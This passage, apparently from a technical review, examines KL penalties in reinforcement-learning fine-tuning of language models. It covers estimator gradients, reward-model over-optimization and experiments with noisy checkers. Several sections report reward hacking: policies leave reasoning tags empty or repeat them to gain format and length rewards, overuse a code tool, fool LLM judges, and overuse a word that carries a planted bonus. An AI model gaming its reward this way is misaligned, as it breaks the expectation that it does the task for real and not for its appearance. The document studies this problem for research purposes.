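This fits the human ratings that Ouyang and colleagues collected. If every run has the same length, a run without a penalty can go past the peak, while one with a moderate penalty settles near it. Early stopping might have ended the run without a penalty near the peak, but the training reward doesn't show where the peak is, so someone would have had to find it another way. Choosing $\beta$ also requires judgement based on something other than the training reward.

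The result may depend on hyperparameters, and PPO's clipping was already slowing the policy's movement in all the runs. Gao and colleagues don't know why clipping seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

### Protecting against reward-model error in other ways

If the KL penalty only limits how far the policy moves, a better safeguard would change the direction of movement. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by checking how easily each advantage could change sign. The sign matters most because it determines whether training makes a response more or less likely.

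A reward model's last layer multiplies a list of features, extracted from the text, by a list of weights. Let $h_i$ be the features of response $i$ and $\bar h$ the group's average. The smallest change in the weights that would flip the sign of the advantage $A_i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{|A_i|}{\lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert},$$

and the method multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_i$. Take two responses whose features both lie 4 units from the average, with advantages of 0.2 and 1. Their values of $\Delta$ are 0.05 and 0.25, so with $\epsilon = 0.04$ the first keeps 20% of its advantage and the second 84%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does nearly the opposite when all the scores in a group are close, because it enlarges small gaps. If $\Delta_i$ is below $\epsilon$, the multiplier is negative and the update reverses direction. That is a bold thing to do to an uncertain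 response, and in one set of runs the team chose $\epsilon$ so that it happened to 40% of them.

They tested this on Reddit summaries, again using a stronger judge in place of people. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the human references in 16% of comparisons before reinforcement learning, 21% after training with Dr. GRPO, and 60% with the new method. The gain was much smaller for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (91% against 90%), and the 1.5-billion-parameter version showed no gain. They used the stronger judge's verdicts to choose the settings for every method, and a real project would have to pay people for those verdicts.

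The new method still needed a large enough KL penalty, since quality collapsed under both it and Dr. GRPO at $\beta = 0.001$. At 0.005 and 0.01, the new method did better than Dr. GRPO with the same penalty. Dr. GRPO's quality peaked at a KL divergence of roughly 100 nats and then fell, and even its peak was below the new method's quality at the end of training. Quality therefore depended on more than KL divergence. This is compatible with the result of Gao and colleagues, because they varied only the strength of the penalty, not which responses the policy learned from.

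*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* goes further and replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward. The idea is that similar responses should have similar true quality, so a sharp peak is probably an error. In its experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty, both with reward models and on maths problems with checkable answers. The theory doesn't cover rewards that are wrong over a broad, flat region, which could plausibly include a steady bonus for longer answers.

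### Why reasoning teams dropped it

*DAPO* argues for dropping the KL penalty because of the training regime, in which learning long reasoning takes a model far from where it started. It also says that reward models are prone to reward hacking, but gives this as a reason to use a rule-based reward, not to drop the penalty.

The mathematics supports a modified version of that case. A perfect score doesn't itself require much movement. A policy that always answers correctly, but otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, is $\log(1/p)$ nats away, which is 1.6 nats from a 20% success rate and 14 nats from one in a million. Actual training also changes wording, length and style along the way, and over a long answer those changes add up. If the policy drifts by 0.01 nats per token, the total is 0.5 nats for a 50-token summary and 100 nats for a 10,000-token solution. With RLHF's usual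 penalty inside the reward and $\beta = 0.05$, the summary loses 0.025 points and the solution loses 5, when a correct answer earns only 1. (GRPO averages its penalty over tokens, so length matters less there.)

Hu and colleagues made a comparison missing from *DAPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with a KL penalty in the reward, with one in the loss, and with neither. Training without a penalty was the most stable and gave the best average accuracy across two maths benchmarks and one benchmark of graduate-level science questions. The penalties slowed learning and used computing time that could have gone into more training. The slower learning could also result from setting the penalty too high, so the finding applies only to the penalty weights they tried.

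They found the same with a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, where leaving the penalty out of the loss again worked best. This doesn't fit well with the suggestion by NVIDIA's researchers that dropping the penalty suits base models and keeping it suits fine-tuned ones.

Their largest model, with 32 billion parameters, also showed no obvious loss of knowledge after training without a KL penalty. It scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 83.3% for the base model. But there was no version trained with the penalty to compare it with, and a multiple-choice test would miss many kinds of loss.

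### Why other teams kept it

ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for long training runs, keeps the KL penalty even though its rewards are verifiable. *Scaling Up RL* reports that *DAPO*'s changes and a higher sampling temperature slowed the loss of entropy, but that a KL penalty slowed it more, and more reliably. The paper also says the penalty reduced overfitting to spurious reward signals, so the team did not assume its checkers were flawless.

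ProRL also resets the reference model from time to time, because a KL penalty against a fixed reference eventually stalls training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this happens at a few hundred steps. Each reset restarts the optimizer, discarding its running averages of past gradients.

After ten resets of the reference model, the policy can be very far from where it began. ProRL and *DAPO* therefore both allow a reasoning model to move far from its starting policy, but only ProRL uses a KL penalty to limit how fast it moves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also combined a KL penalty with resets.

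*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that resets helped in RLHF, although in principle they should be risky with a learned reward because they let the policy leave the region where the reward model is accurate. The paper attributes the benefit to resets leading the policy towards flatter regions, where the reward model made fewer errors. If so, distance from the original model is a poor guide to the reward model's accuracy, even though the argument for a KL penalty is strongest with learned rewards.

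Two studies of models that work with images also found benefits from a KL penalty under checkable rewards. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained on questions about the layout of filmed spaces. It reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse and that a $\beta$ of only 0.0001 prevented it, though it suggests that the task may be unusual in this respect. In *APO* (2025), whether the penalty helped depended on the benchmark. The model trained without it did better at most steps on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, but consistently worse on general benchmarks, apparently because it had forgotten earlier skills.

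There are also ways to keep the penalty only where it helps. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weakens it on tokens where the pretrained model was unsure, leaving the policy free to explore there, and reports better results than with the standard penalty on the addition of long numbers. Matrenok and colleagues vary it by question. They show that if the goal is for at least one of $k$ attempts to succeed, the best policy is the one that ordinary training would reach with a penalty of

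$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}}.$$

With $k = 4$, a question that the final policy solves 90% of the time gets 250 times the base penalty, and one it solves 10% of the time gets about a third of it. Even if the checker makes no mistakes, the strong penalty on easy questions stops the policy from narrowing its answers to gain the last few points, and the weak one on hard questions leaves it room to learn. Their experiments on maths and code confirmed that varying the penalty this way controls the loss of variety.

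### Policies game checkers too

Hu and colleagues say that a minimal rule-based reward leaves no room for hacking. They gave 1 point for a matching answer and nothing for format, and in preliminary experiments they found that more complicated rewards could be exploited. Other teams' experience supports this.

In the study of filmed spaces, responses earned a reward for placing their reasoning between two tags. The model sometimes left nothing between the tags and still earned the reward. The team added a reward for length, and some responses then just repeated the tags to become longer. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) describes a similar problem with an agent that could run code to solve maths problems. Without a reward for using the tool, the agent's early programs failed so often that it stopped writing code. With that reward, it called the tool so often that it ran out of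 space before submitting an answer, and accuracy fell. To fix this, the researchers gradually phased out the reward during training.

In both cases the policy exploited an added reward for format, length or tool use, but not the check against the correct answer. That check can also be exploited when a language model performs it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to fool a judge three times its size on school maths, even though the judge was given the correct answer, and the policy's true accuracy collapsed.

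A small penalty would do little against such exploits. If an empty pair of tags earns an extra 0.1 points and $\beta$ is 0.0001, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of producing it by $e^{1000}$ relative to the reference policy. Both teams with rule-based rewards changed the reward instead.

### How much the type of reward explains

Studies that use the same type of reward disagree about whether a KL penalty helps, so the type of reward doesn't decide it. With checkable rewards, Hu and colleagues got their best results without a penalty, training on questions about filmed spaces collapsed without one, and results in *APO* were mixed. With learned rewards, human raters disliked models trained without a penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had no benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier. Teams also compute the penalty differently, which adds to the disagreement.

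Reward type better explains how strong the safeguard has to be. A reward model can score a bad response above a good one by any margin and on any prompt, so some limit on how far the policy moves, or some way of discounting doubtful scores, is close to essential in a long RLHF run. The KL weights in two studies fit this pattern. A $\beta$ of 0.001 was too weak to prevent collapse for Ono and colleagues, while 0.0001 was enough with rule-based rewards on filmed spaces. This is only loose support, because the studies used different models and rewards on different scales.

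The rest of the conflict, probably the larger part, comes from what else the penalty protects and whether studies measured it. Counting correct maths answers can show that the penalty slows training, but not whether it preserves the model's writing or general knowledge, even if the answer checker is perfect.

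## How the KL penalty is computed

GRPO moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss and also computes it with a different formula. Two studies that both remove "the KL penalty" may therefore have removed different penalties.

Shao and colleagues introduced the new formula as part of GRPO while training against a learned reward model rather than verifiable rewards, with β = 0.04. They moved the penalty into the loss to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantage. *DeepSeek-R1* kept this design, and much RLVR work inherited it. *Logic-RL* (2025), which uses rule-based rewards, added both the new placement and the formula to REINFORCE++, partly because the formula never gives a negative value.

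### Two estimates of the same divergence

The KL divergence is an average over everything the policy might write, so training software has to estimate it from the sampled tokens. If $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ is the ratio of a token's two probabilities, the two common estimates are

$$K1 = -\log r, \qquad K3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

K1 is the log-probability ratio that RLHF subtracts from the reward. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) proposed K3 as a less noisy way to measure the divergence. K3 adds $r-1$ to K1, where $r$ is the reference model's probability for a sample divided by the policy's. This term averages zero over the policy's own samples, so it cancels much of the noise without changing the expected value. In an example with two normal distributions and a true divergence of 0.005, K1's standard deviation was 20 times the true value and K3's was 1.42 times. At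 a true divergence of 0.5, the figures were 2 and 1.7, so K3's advantage was much smaller when the distributions were further apart.

Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. For A, $r$ is 0.833, so K1 is $\log 1.2 = 0.182$ and K3 is $0.833 - 1 + 0.182 = 0.016$.

| Estimate | Token A (0.5 to 0.6) | Token B (0.5 to 0.4) | Average over the policy's samples |
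|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.020 |
| K3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.020 |

Both averages equal the true divergence, but K3 is the better measurement here because its individual values are much closer to that value. Training, however, uses the gradient of the penalty, and a good estimate of a quantity can give a bad estimate of its gradient.

### Why an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient

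Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, explain how this happens. Let $k$ be either estimate. The divergence is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y)\,k(y)$ over all possible outputs, and both factors depend on the policy's parameters. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]}_{\text{change in the estimate}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]}_{\text{change in the sampling}}.$$

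The gradient of the expected penalty has two terms, one from the change in the estimate $k$ and one from the change in how tokens are sampled. Putting the penalty in the loss gives only the first term, because the software differentiates $k$ for tokens it has already sampled. Putting it in the reward gives only the second, because $k$ is then a fixed number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. If $k$ is unbiased, the two terms add up to the right gradient, but either term alone may be wrong.

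For K1, the gradient of the estimate is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the whole KL gradient, while putting it in the loss gives only noise.

For K3, differentiating gives $(1-r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big).$$

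This is the gradient of the KL divergence with the policy and the reference model swapped. (Tang and Munos call the swapped version the reverse divergence, while other papers call it the forward one.) K3 in the loss pulls the policy towards the reference model, but Tang and Munos consider this incidental. Multiplying $r-1$ by any constant would leave the KL estimate unbiased but scale the pull on the policy by that constant.

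The two-token example shows the size of these errors. Its parameter is the log-odds of token A. In the table, a positive number means the penalty pulls the policy back towards 0.5, and a negative number means it pushes the policy further away.

| Calculation | Pull when A is at 0.6 | Pull when A is at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.097 | 0.198 |
| K1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.198 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
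| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 |

Subtracting K3 from the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model because K3 is never negative. The deduction discourages a token that has become too rare as well as one that has become too common, and here it is larger for the rare token.

K3 in the loss is nearly right at 0.6 but twice as strong as it should be at 0.9. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that it can also be too weak. K3 in the loss multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by $1-r$, while K1 in the reward multiplies it by $-\log r$. If a token's probability has risen from 0.001 to 0.9, these factors are about 1 and 6.8, so K3's factor barely depends on how unlikely the token once was. If the probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.005, they are −99 and −4.6, so sampling that token once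 can cause a huge update with K3.

### Later tokens and older samples

GRPO also computes its KL penalty separately for each token. A token may be likely under the reference model but lead to a continuation that is not. When K1 is in the reward, the penalty on that continuation can lower the earlier token's return. GRPO's token-by-token loss omits this effect, so Tang and Munos describe it as giving at best part of the full gradient.

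*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies another error in GRPO's KL term. When samples come from an older policy, GRPO corrects the advantage term with PPO's probability ratio, $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, but leaves the ratio out of the KL term. Zhang and colleagues multiply K3 by it. Their full method beat DAPO by up to 6 points on AIME, but it also changed the clipping and updated the reference model during training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the correction.

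*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's report on a later model, uses the same correction. It attributes noisy updates and unstable training to the original K3 term when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does. The ratio helps even at the first update on a batch, when it equals 1, because its gradient accounts for the change in sampling that the original term misses. In the two-token example at 0.6, this adds −0.003 to 0.100, which gives the exact 0.097.

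### How much the choice matters in practice

The bias in K3's gradient may hardly matter when the policy stays close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths with a rule-based reward and β = 0.001. K3 in the loss and the correct gradient reached about the same reward at each distance from the reference model. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence between them, which was large at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, but K3 in the loss made little progress.

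Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four combinations of estimate and placement. They used RLOO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 maths problems, with a rule to check the final answers. They trained only on fresh samples, with five responses per prompt and at most 1,024 tokens per response, and tested β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

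The results match the signs in the table. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably. K1 in the loss was unstable at some values of β, including three of the four for Llama. Where it was stable, it performed about as well as no penalty. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value of β.

Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable versions on new questions. For Qwen at β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored 6.21% higher than K3 in the loss on two maths tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. These gains are relative, so a 19.06% gain would raise a score of 40% to about 48%. Llama gained more on maths (15.94%) than on science (3.65%). K1 in the reward was better for both models, but the results don't show that it mainly helps with unfamiliar subjects.

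The bias in the gradient probably explains some of this lead. In a shorter run with Qwen, Shah and colleagues put K3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient. This beat using K3 in the loss alone on every test, although using K3 in the reward alone had made training collapse.

But they compared the methods at equal β, not at equal distance from the reference model. Lower values of β gave higher scores in both stable setups, so some of K1's lead could come from a penalty that restrained the policy less. Their measurements of divergence and entropy didn't explain the gap.

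### Training on samples from older policies

In large training systems, some processors often keep generating responses while others update the policy. This asynchronous training saves time, but the responses may come from a policy that is many updates old.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the Countdown arithmetic game using Dr. GRPO with β = 0.005, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, where a higher level allows older samples. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, and remained so with K1 in the loss or K3 in the reward. It was stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. They found the same pattern in maths training with Qwen2.5-7B at level 10.

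The reason may be that the penalty slows changes to the policy, which keeps it closer to the older policies that produced the samples. An unbiased gradient can't be the reason, because none of the four versions has one when the samples are old.

*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) followed the advice to put the penalty in the reward when training Qwen2-1.5B on school maths with a high degree of asynchrony. With β = 0.001, the penalty did not prevent collapse, and it lowered the best accuracy reached. Shah and colleagues used a β five times as large, with a different model and algorithm, so the penalty here may have been too weak.

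Using K1 on old samples can also introduce a bias related to response length, according to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026). In the two-token example, this could happen if the samples come from an old policy that gave each token a probability of 0.5, and the penalty is the log-ratio of the current policy (0.6 and 0.4) to that old one. The log-ratio averages −0.020 per token over these samples, so subtracting it gives a bonus that grows, on average, with response length.

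If the main problem is old samples, it may be better to penalize distance from the policy that generated the data than distance from the reference model. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) does this, and reports that its full method learned more from the same number of responses on shopping, tool-use, game and programming tasks. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) omits the penalty towards the initial model from all the methods it compares. A team can therefore drop the usual KL penalty and still use KL divergence to stabilize training.

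### What this means for claims that the penalty is useless

Some tests of the KL penalty could not have shown a benefit. In their work on KL regularization, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths with K1 in the loss and β = 0.5, a very large value. The training curves were almost the same as with no penalty, whereas K3 in the loss at the same β visibly held the reward down. A team that put K1 in the loss by mistake would conclude that the penalty was useless, whatever type of reward it used. Tang and Munos suspect that such errors affect open-source training code, including the widely used library TRL.

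A claim that the penalty is useless in RLVR should therefore specify which KL estimate was used, whether it was in the reward or the loss, the value of β, and how old the samples were. A test of K3 in the loss provides little evidence about K1 in the reward, and a result from fresh samples may not hold for asynchronous training.

Even a correctly computed penalty isn't worth using for every task. In a code-reasoning test by Shah and colleagues, with fresh samples and β = 0.1, training without a penalty worked best. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, which uses the corrected K3, reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in maths, while other subjects benefit from different strengths. Hu and colleagues also tried the penalty in both the reward and the loss, and got their best results with neither. There are therefore reasons besides a faulty formula to drop the penalty in maths training on fresh samples.

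*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in reinforcement learning, advises teams to put the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt the corrected K3. That advice needs care with GRPO, because Shah and colleagues tested this placement with RLOO and Dr. GRPO, neither of which divides by the group's standard deviation as GRPO does. If all the answers to a question are correct, their rewards differ only because of the penalty, and GRPO's division enlarges those differences however small they are. The penalty then determines the whole update for that question, and lowering β doesn't help because the division cancels β.

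Shah and colleagues used no learned reward, so their study can't show whether K1 in the reward is also the better choice in RLHF. The derivation of the gradients applies to any reward, but the effect on quality may not carry over, because a reward model can become less accurate as the policy moves. Some evidence suggests that the estimate matters in RLHF too. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces K1's noise by averaging over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one. In its experiments, this made RLHF more stable and more often gave the best reward available at a given distance from the reference model.

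## Experiments that change the reward and hold the rest fixed

Most teams, including Shah and colleagues, have used only one kind of reward. A few have trained the same model on both kinds, or have changed one property of the reward, such as its error rate, and kept the rest of the recipe fixed. These experiments come closest to separating the effect of the reward from that of the training regime.

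### A maths checker and a reward model for the same policy

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with direct preference optimization (DPO) under two kinds of reward, starting every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked final answers to maths problems against the known solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored responses to requests that people had typed into ChatGPT.

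DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities under the reference model. It uses the reward only to choose the pair. Its coefficient β, like the coefficient of a KL penalty, controls how strongly DPO keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Offline DPO draws all its responses from the starting model before training, while online DPO draws new ones from the current policy at every step. An intermediate version generates responses with a model that it updates every 10 steps. Math500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and the other columns are win rates or scores from two judges.

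| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

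(The headings of the paper's main chat table appear to swap two columns. The order here follows a later table in the paper and the form of the error bars.)

On maths, online DPO and GRPO perform similarly, with a gap of 0.6 points, or about half of either score's standard error. On chat, online DPO leads GRPO in three columns and trails in the fourth, so changing the reward did not clearly change the ranking. Training on fresh responses helped with both rewards, possibly more on chat. Offline DPO achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on Math500, but 46% or 24% on AlpacaEval, depending on the judge.

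The two tasks differed in more than the reward. For online DPO, β was 0.1 on maths and 0.01 on chat, and the team updated the reference model during training on maths but not on chat. Adam's ε, a constant that keeps updates small when gradients are tiny, was 10,000 times larger on maths. Length limits, batch sizes and gradient clipping also differed.

GRPO's settings differed less between the two rewards. Both runs used β = 0.001, a fixed reference model, no critic and one update per batch, and the paper's formula subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. These settings are close to those many reasoning teams had adopted by 2026, and they worked with a reward model. Ono and colleagues had seen quality collapse at the same β, but Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest held-out reward after correcting for length. This is a form of early stopping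 and may have partly substituted for a stronger KL penalty.

Another run suggests that separate settings weren't essential. The team trained a model with online DPO on batches that mixed maths problems and chat requests, using a single β of 0.01 and a fixed reference model. The resulting model scored 57.3 on Math500, close to the 58.7 from maths training alone. On AlpacaEval with the GPT-4o judge, it scored 65.6, compared with 62.8 from chat training alone.

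Training only on chat lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, whereas training only on maths slightly raised the chat scores. Teams use a KL penalty to limit drops like the one on Math500.

### Long reasoning with a learned reward

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained models to write out their reasoning before replying, but scored the replies with a reward model instead of the usual checker. They made 40 training runs from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using about 7,500 chat prompts, and paired each reasoning model with one that answered directly. The table gives the reasoning models' averages over three chat benchmarks. An average can be negative because one benchmark is scored from −100 to 100.

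| Starting model | Before RL | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 11.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 18.8 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned further | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned further | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | −28.7 | −21.1 | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | −20.8 | 3.7 | −19.4 | 29.0 |

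GRPO did best from every starting point. It beat PPO in 11 of 12 comparisons, including those with models that answered directly. A learned reward therefore doesn't by itself make a critic necessary, which agrees with what Ahmadian and colleagues found on shorter responses.

It is less clear how much the critic contributed to PPO's lower scores. PPO barely improved the pretrained Qwen model, while GRPO raised its average by 50 points, and a gap that large suggests the PPO run failed. The paper lists no value for λ and no critic pretraining, which determined whether PPO worked in the maths studies. DPO's low scores are also weak evidence against DPO, because the team drew its responses from the initial model, which makes it offline by Lanchantin and colleagues' definition.

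From the fine-tuned starting points, GRPO's lead over PPO averaged about 5 points when the model reasoned first and about 3 when it answered directly. If that difference is real, it fits the regime explanation, in which a poorly set-up critic does more harm when outputs are longer. But each average comes from four pairs of single runs. The reasoning was also short, averaging about 260 tokens in the only model for which the paper reports a length, so these runs don't show what happens with 10,000-token outputs.

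Bhaskar and colleagues also changed the reward while keeping the hyperparameters and the number of steps the same. Theirs is probably the cleanest swap of a reward model for a checker. They trained the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO for 120 steps on chat, on maths, or on alternating batches of the two. These are the scores of the reasoning version.

| Trained on | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
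|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Chat, with a reward model | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |
| Both | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Maths, with a checker | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |

A single set of GRPO settings, including β = 0.001 and eight responses per prompt, worked with either reward. The mixed run came close to the maths-only score with half as many maths batches. However, the same β may not have constrained the policy equally under both rewards, because the reward model's scores have a standard deviation of about 13.6, while a 0-or-1 reward's can't exceed 0.5. Unless the code divided the advantages by their standard deviation, the KL penalty was probably far weaker relative to the learned reward than to the 0-or-1 reward.

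Changing the reward model mattered more than changing the algorithm. Switching to a newer reward model from the same developers raised the fine-tuned Llama's chat average from 35.4 to 39.0, while ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, gave 14.8. Learned rewards differ so much from each other that the average varied by 24 points across them, compared with a 10-point gap between PPO and GRPO on the same policy.

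### Entropy and length

Lanchantin and colleagues tracked entropy throughout training. It fell sharply on maths with both online DPO and GRPO, but less on chat. They suggest that the reward model's graded scores and the nature of the task may both contribute to the difference.

The first suggestion is doubtful because the difference in entropy also appeared with online DPO, which reduces either kind of reward to one preferred and one rejected response. Theory also predicts the opposite difference, since a learned reward favours a single top-scoring response while a correct checker accepts any right answer. The more likely causes are the tasks and the different settings for β, the reference model and Adam. Adding an entropy bonus at four strengths did not reliably keep entropy stable on maths.

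On chat, responses tended to grow longer because the reward model scored long responses higher. On maths with a fixed reference model, online DPO sometimes collapsed into very short responses and accuracy fell. Training initially favoured short answers because the starting model's short answers were more often right than its long ones, even though a correct checker does not reward brevity itself. When the team updated the reference model during training, the collapse did not occur and responses gradually became longer.

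A learned reward can therefore change reply length through its own bias, and a verifiable reward can change it through a correlation between length and success. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained with a reward model, replies grew by about 170 words whether or not the policy reasoned first. Both kinds of policy also learned to praise their own answers more often.

### Checkers with added errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately added errors to a checker to test how much its accuracy matters. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short programming problems, each with three unit tests, and set the reward to the share of tests that a program passed. They added errors only during training and scored the finished policy on 90 other problems with the unaltered tests.

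The main experiment reversed every test result for a whole group of programs with probability $p$. The average score over two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of error-free training for every error rate tested up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but dropped substantially at 40%. With so few problems and seeds, the true loss could be larger. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

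Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage $A$ in it, so the average advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

The average advantage still points in the right direction as long as the error rate $p$ is below one half. It keeps 60% of its size when $p$ is 20%, but only 20% when $p$ is 40%.

The pattern of the errors mattered as well as their rate. Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns, all with 10% errors.

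| Test results reversed together | Final score, Qwen3-8B | Final score, GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every program in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that hit individual programs did more harm than errors shared by the group, although many cells come from one or two runs. Ties partly explain this. Suppose eight programs all fail every test. Reversing the whole group's results leaves the programs tied, so the policy learns nothing from them. Reversing each program's results independently breaks the tie 57% of the time, and if only one program gets a false pass, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation contributes to the harm. Without that division, all four patterns would have the same expected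 advantage, though not the same amount of noise.

These errors were random and changed each time a problem came up, so a policy could not learn to exploit them. Plesner and colleagues got a different result when, instead of running the tests, they used a language model to predict which tests a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B finished at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising, as happens when a policy over-optimizes a learned reward. Both judges recognized more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller judge accepted were wrong. The team never gave both judges the same programs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of how easily a policy could exploit them.

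Bhaskar and colleagues planted a purely systematic error in their reward model by adding half a standard deviation to the score of any response containing the word "absolutely". The reasoning model used the word in 1% of responses at first and in 96% after 70 steps. The model that answered directly took 100 steps to reach 95%.

A checker could be wrong at random 20% of the time with little effect, while one consistent bonus in a learned reward came to dominate the policy's behavior in 100 steps. This difference may not be due to the type of reward, because the type of error changed too.

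Unlike random errors, consistent errors do not average out, whether they come from a reward model or from a checker such as the maths judge that accepted a single opening brace.

### Rewards from the probability of the reference answer

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, had the policy write its reasoning $z$ about a question $x$ and then computed how likely the policy was to give the reference answer $a^*$ next. They used either that probability or its logarithm as the reward:

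$$R_{\text{prob}} = \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z), \qquad R_{\log} = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z).$$

If some reasoning leads to the reference answer 80% of the time, an exact-match reward is 1 on 80% of sampled answers and 0 on the rest, while the probability reward is always 0.8. Both average 0.8, so replacing the exact-match reward with the probability reward makes a binary reward continuous without changing what it measures.

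The team trained two 3-billion-parameter models with RLOO's baseline and 32 samples per question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of maths problems, first when the policy always picks its most likely token and then when it samples.

| Model and problems | Most likely token: exact match | Probability | Log-probability | Sampled: exact match | Probability | Log-probability |
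|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 44.2 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
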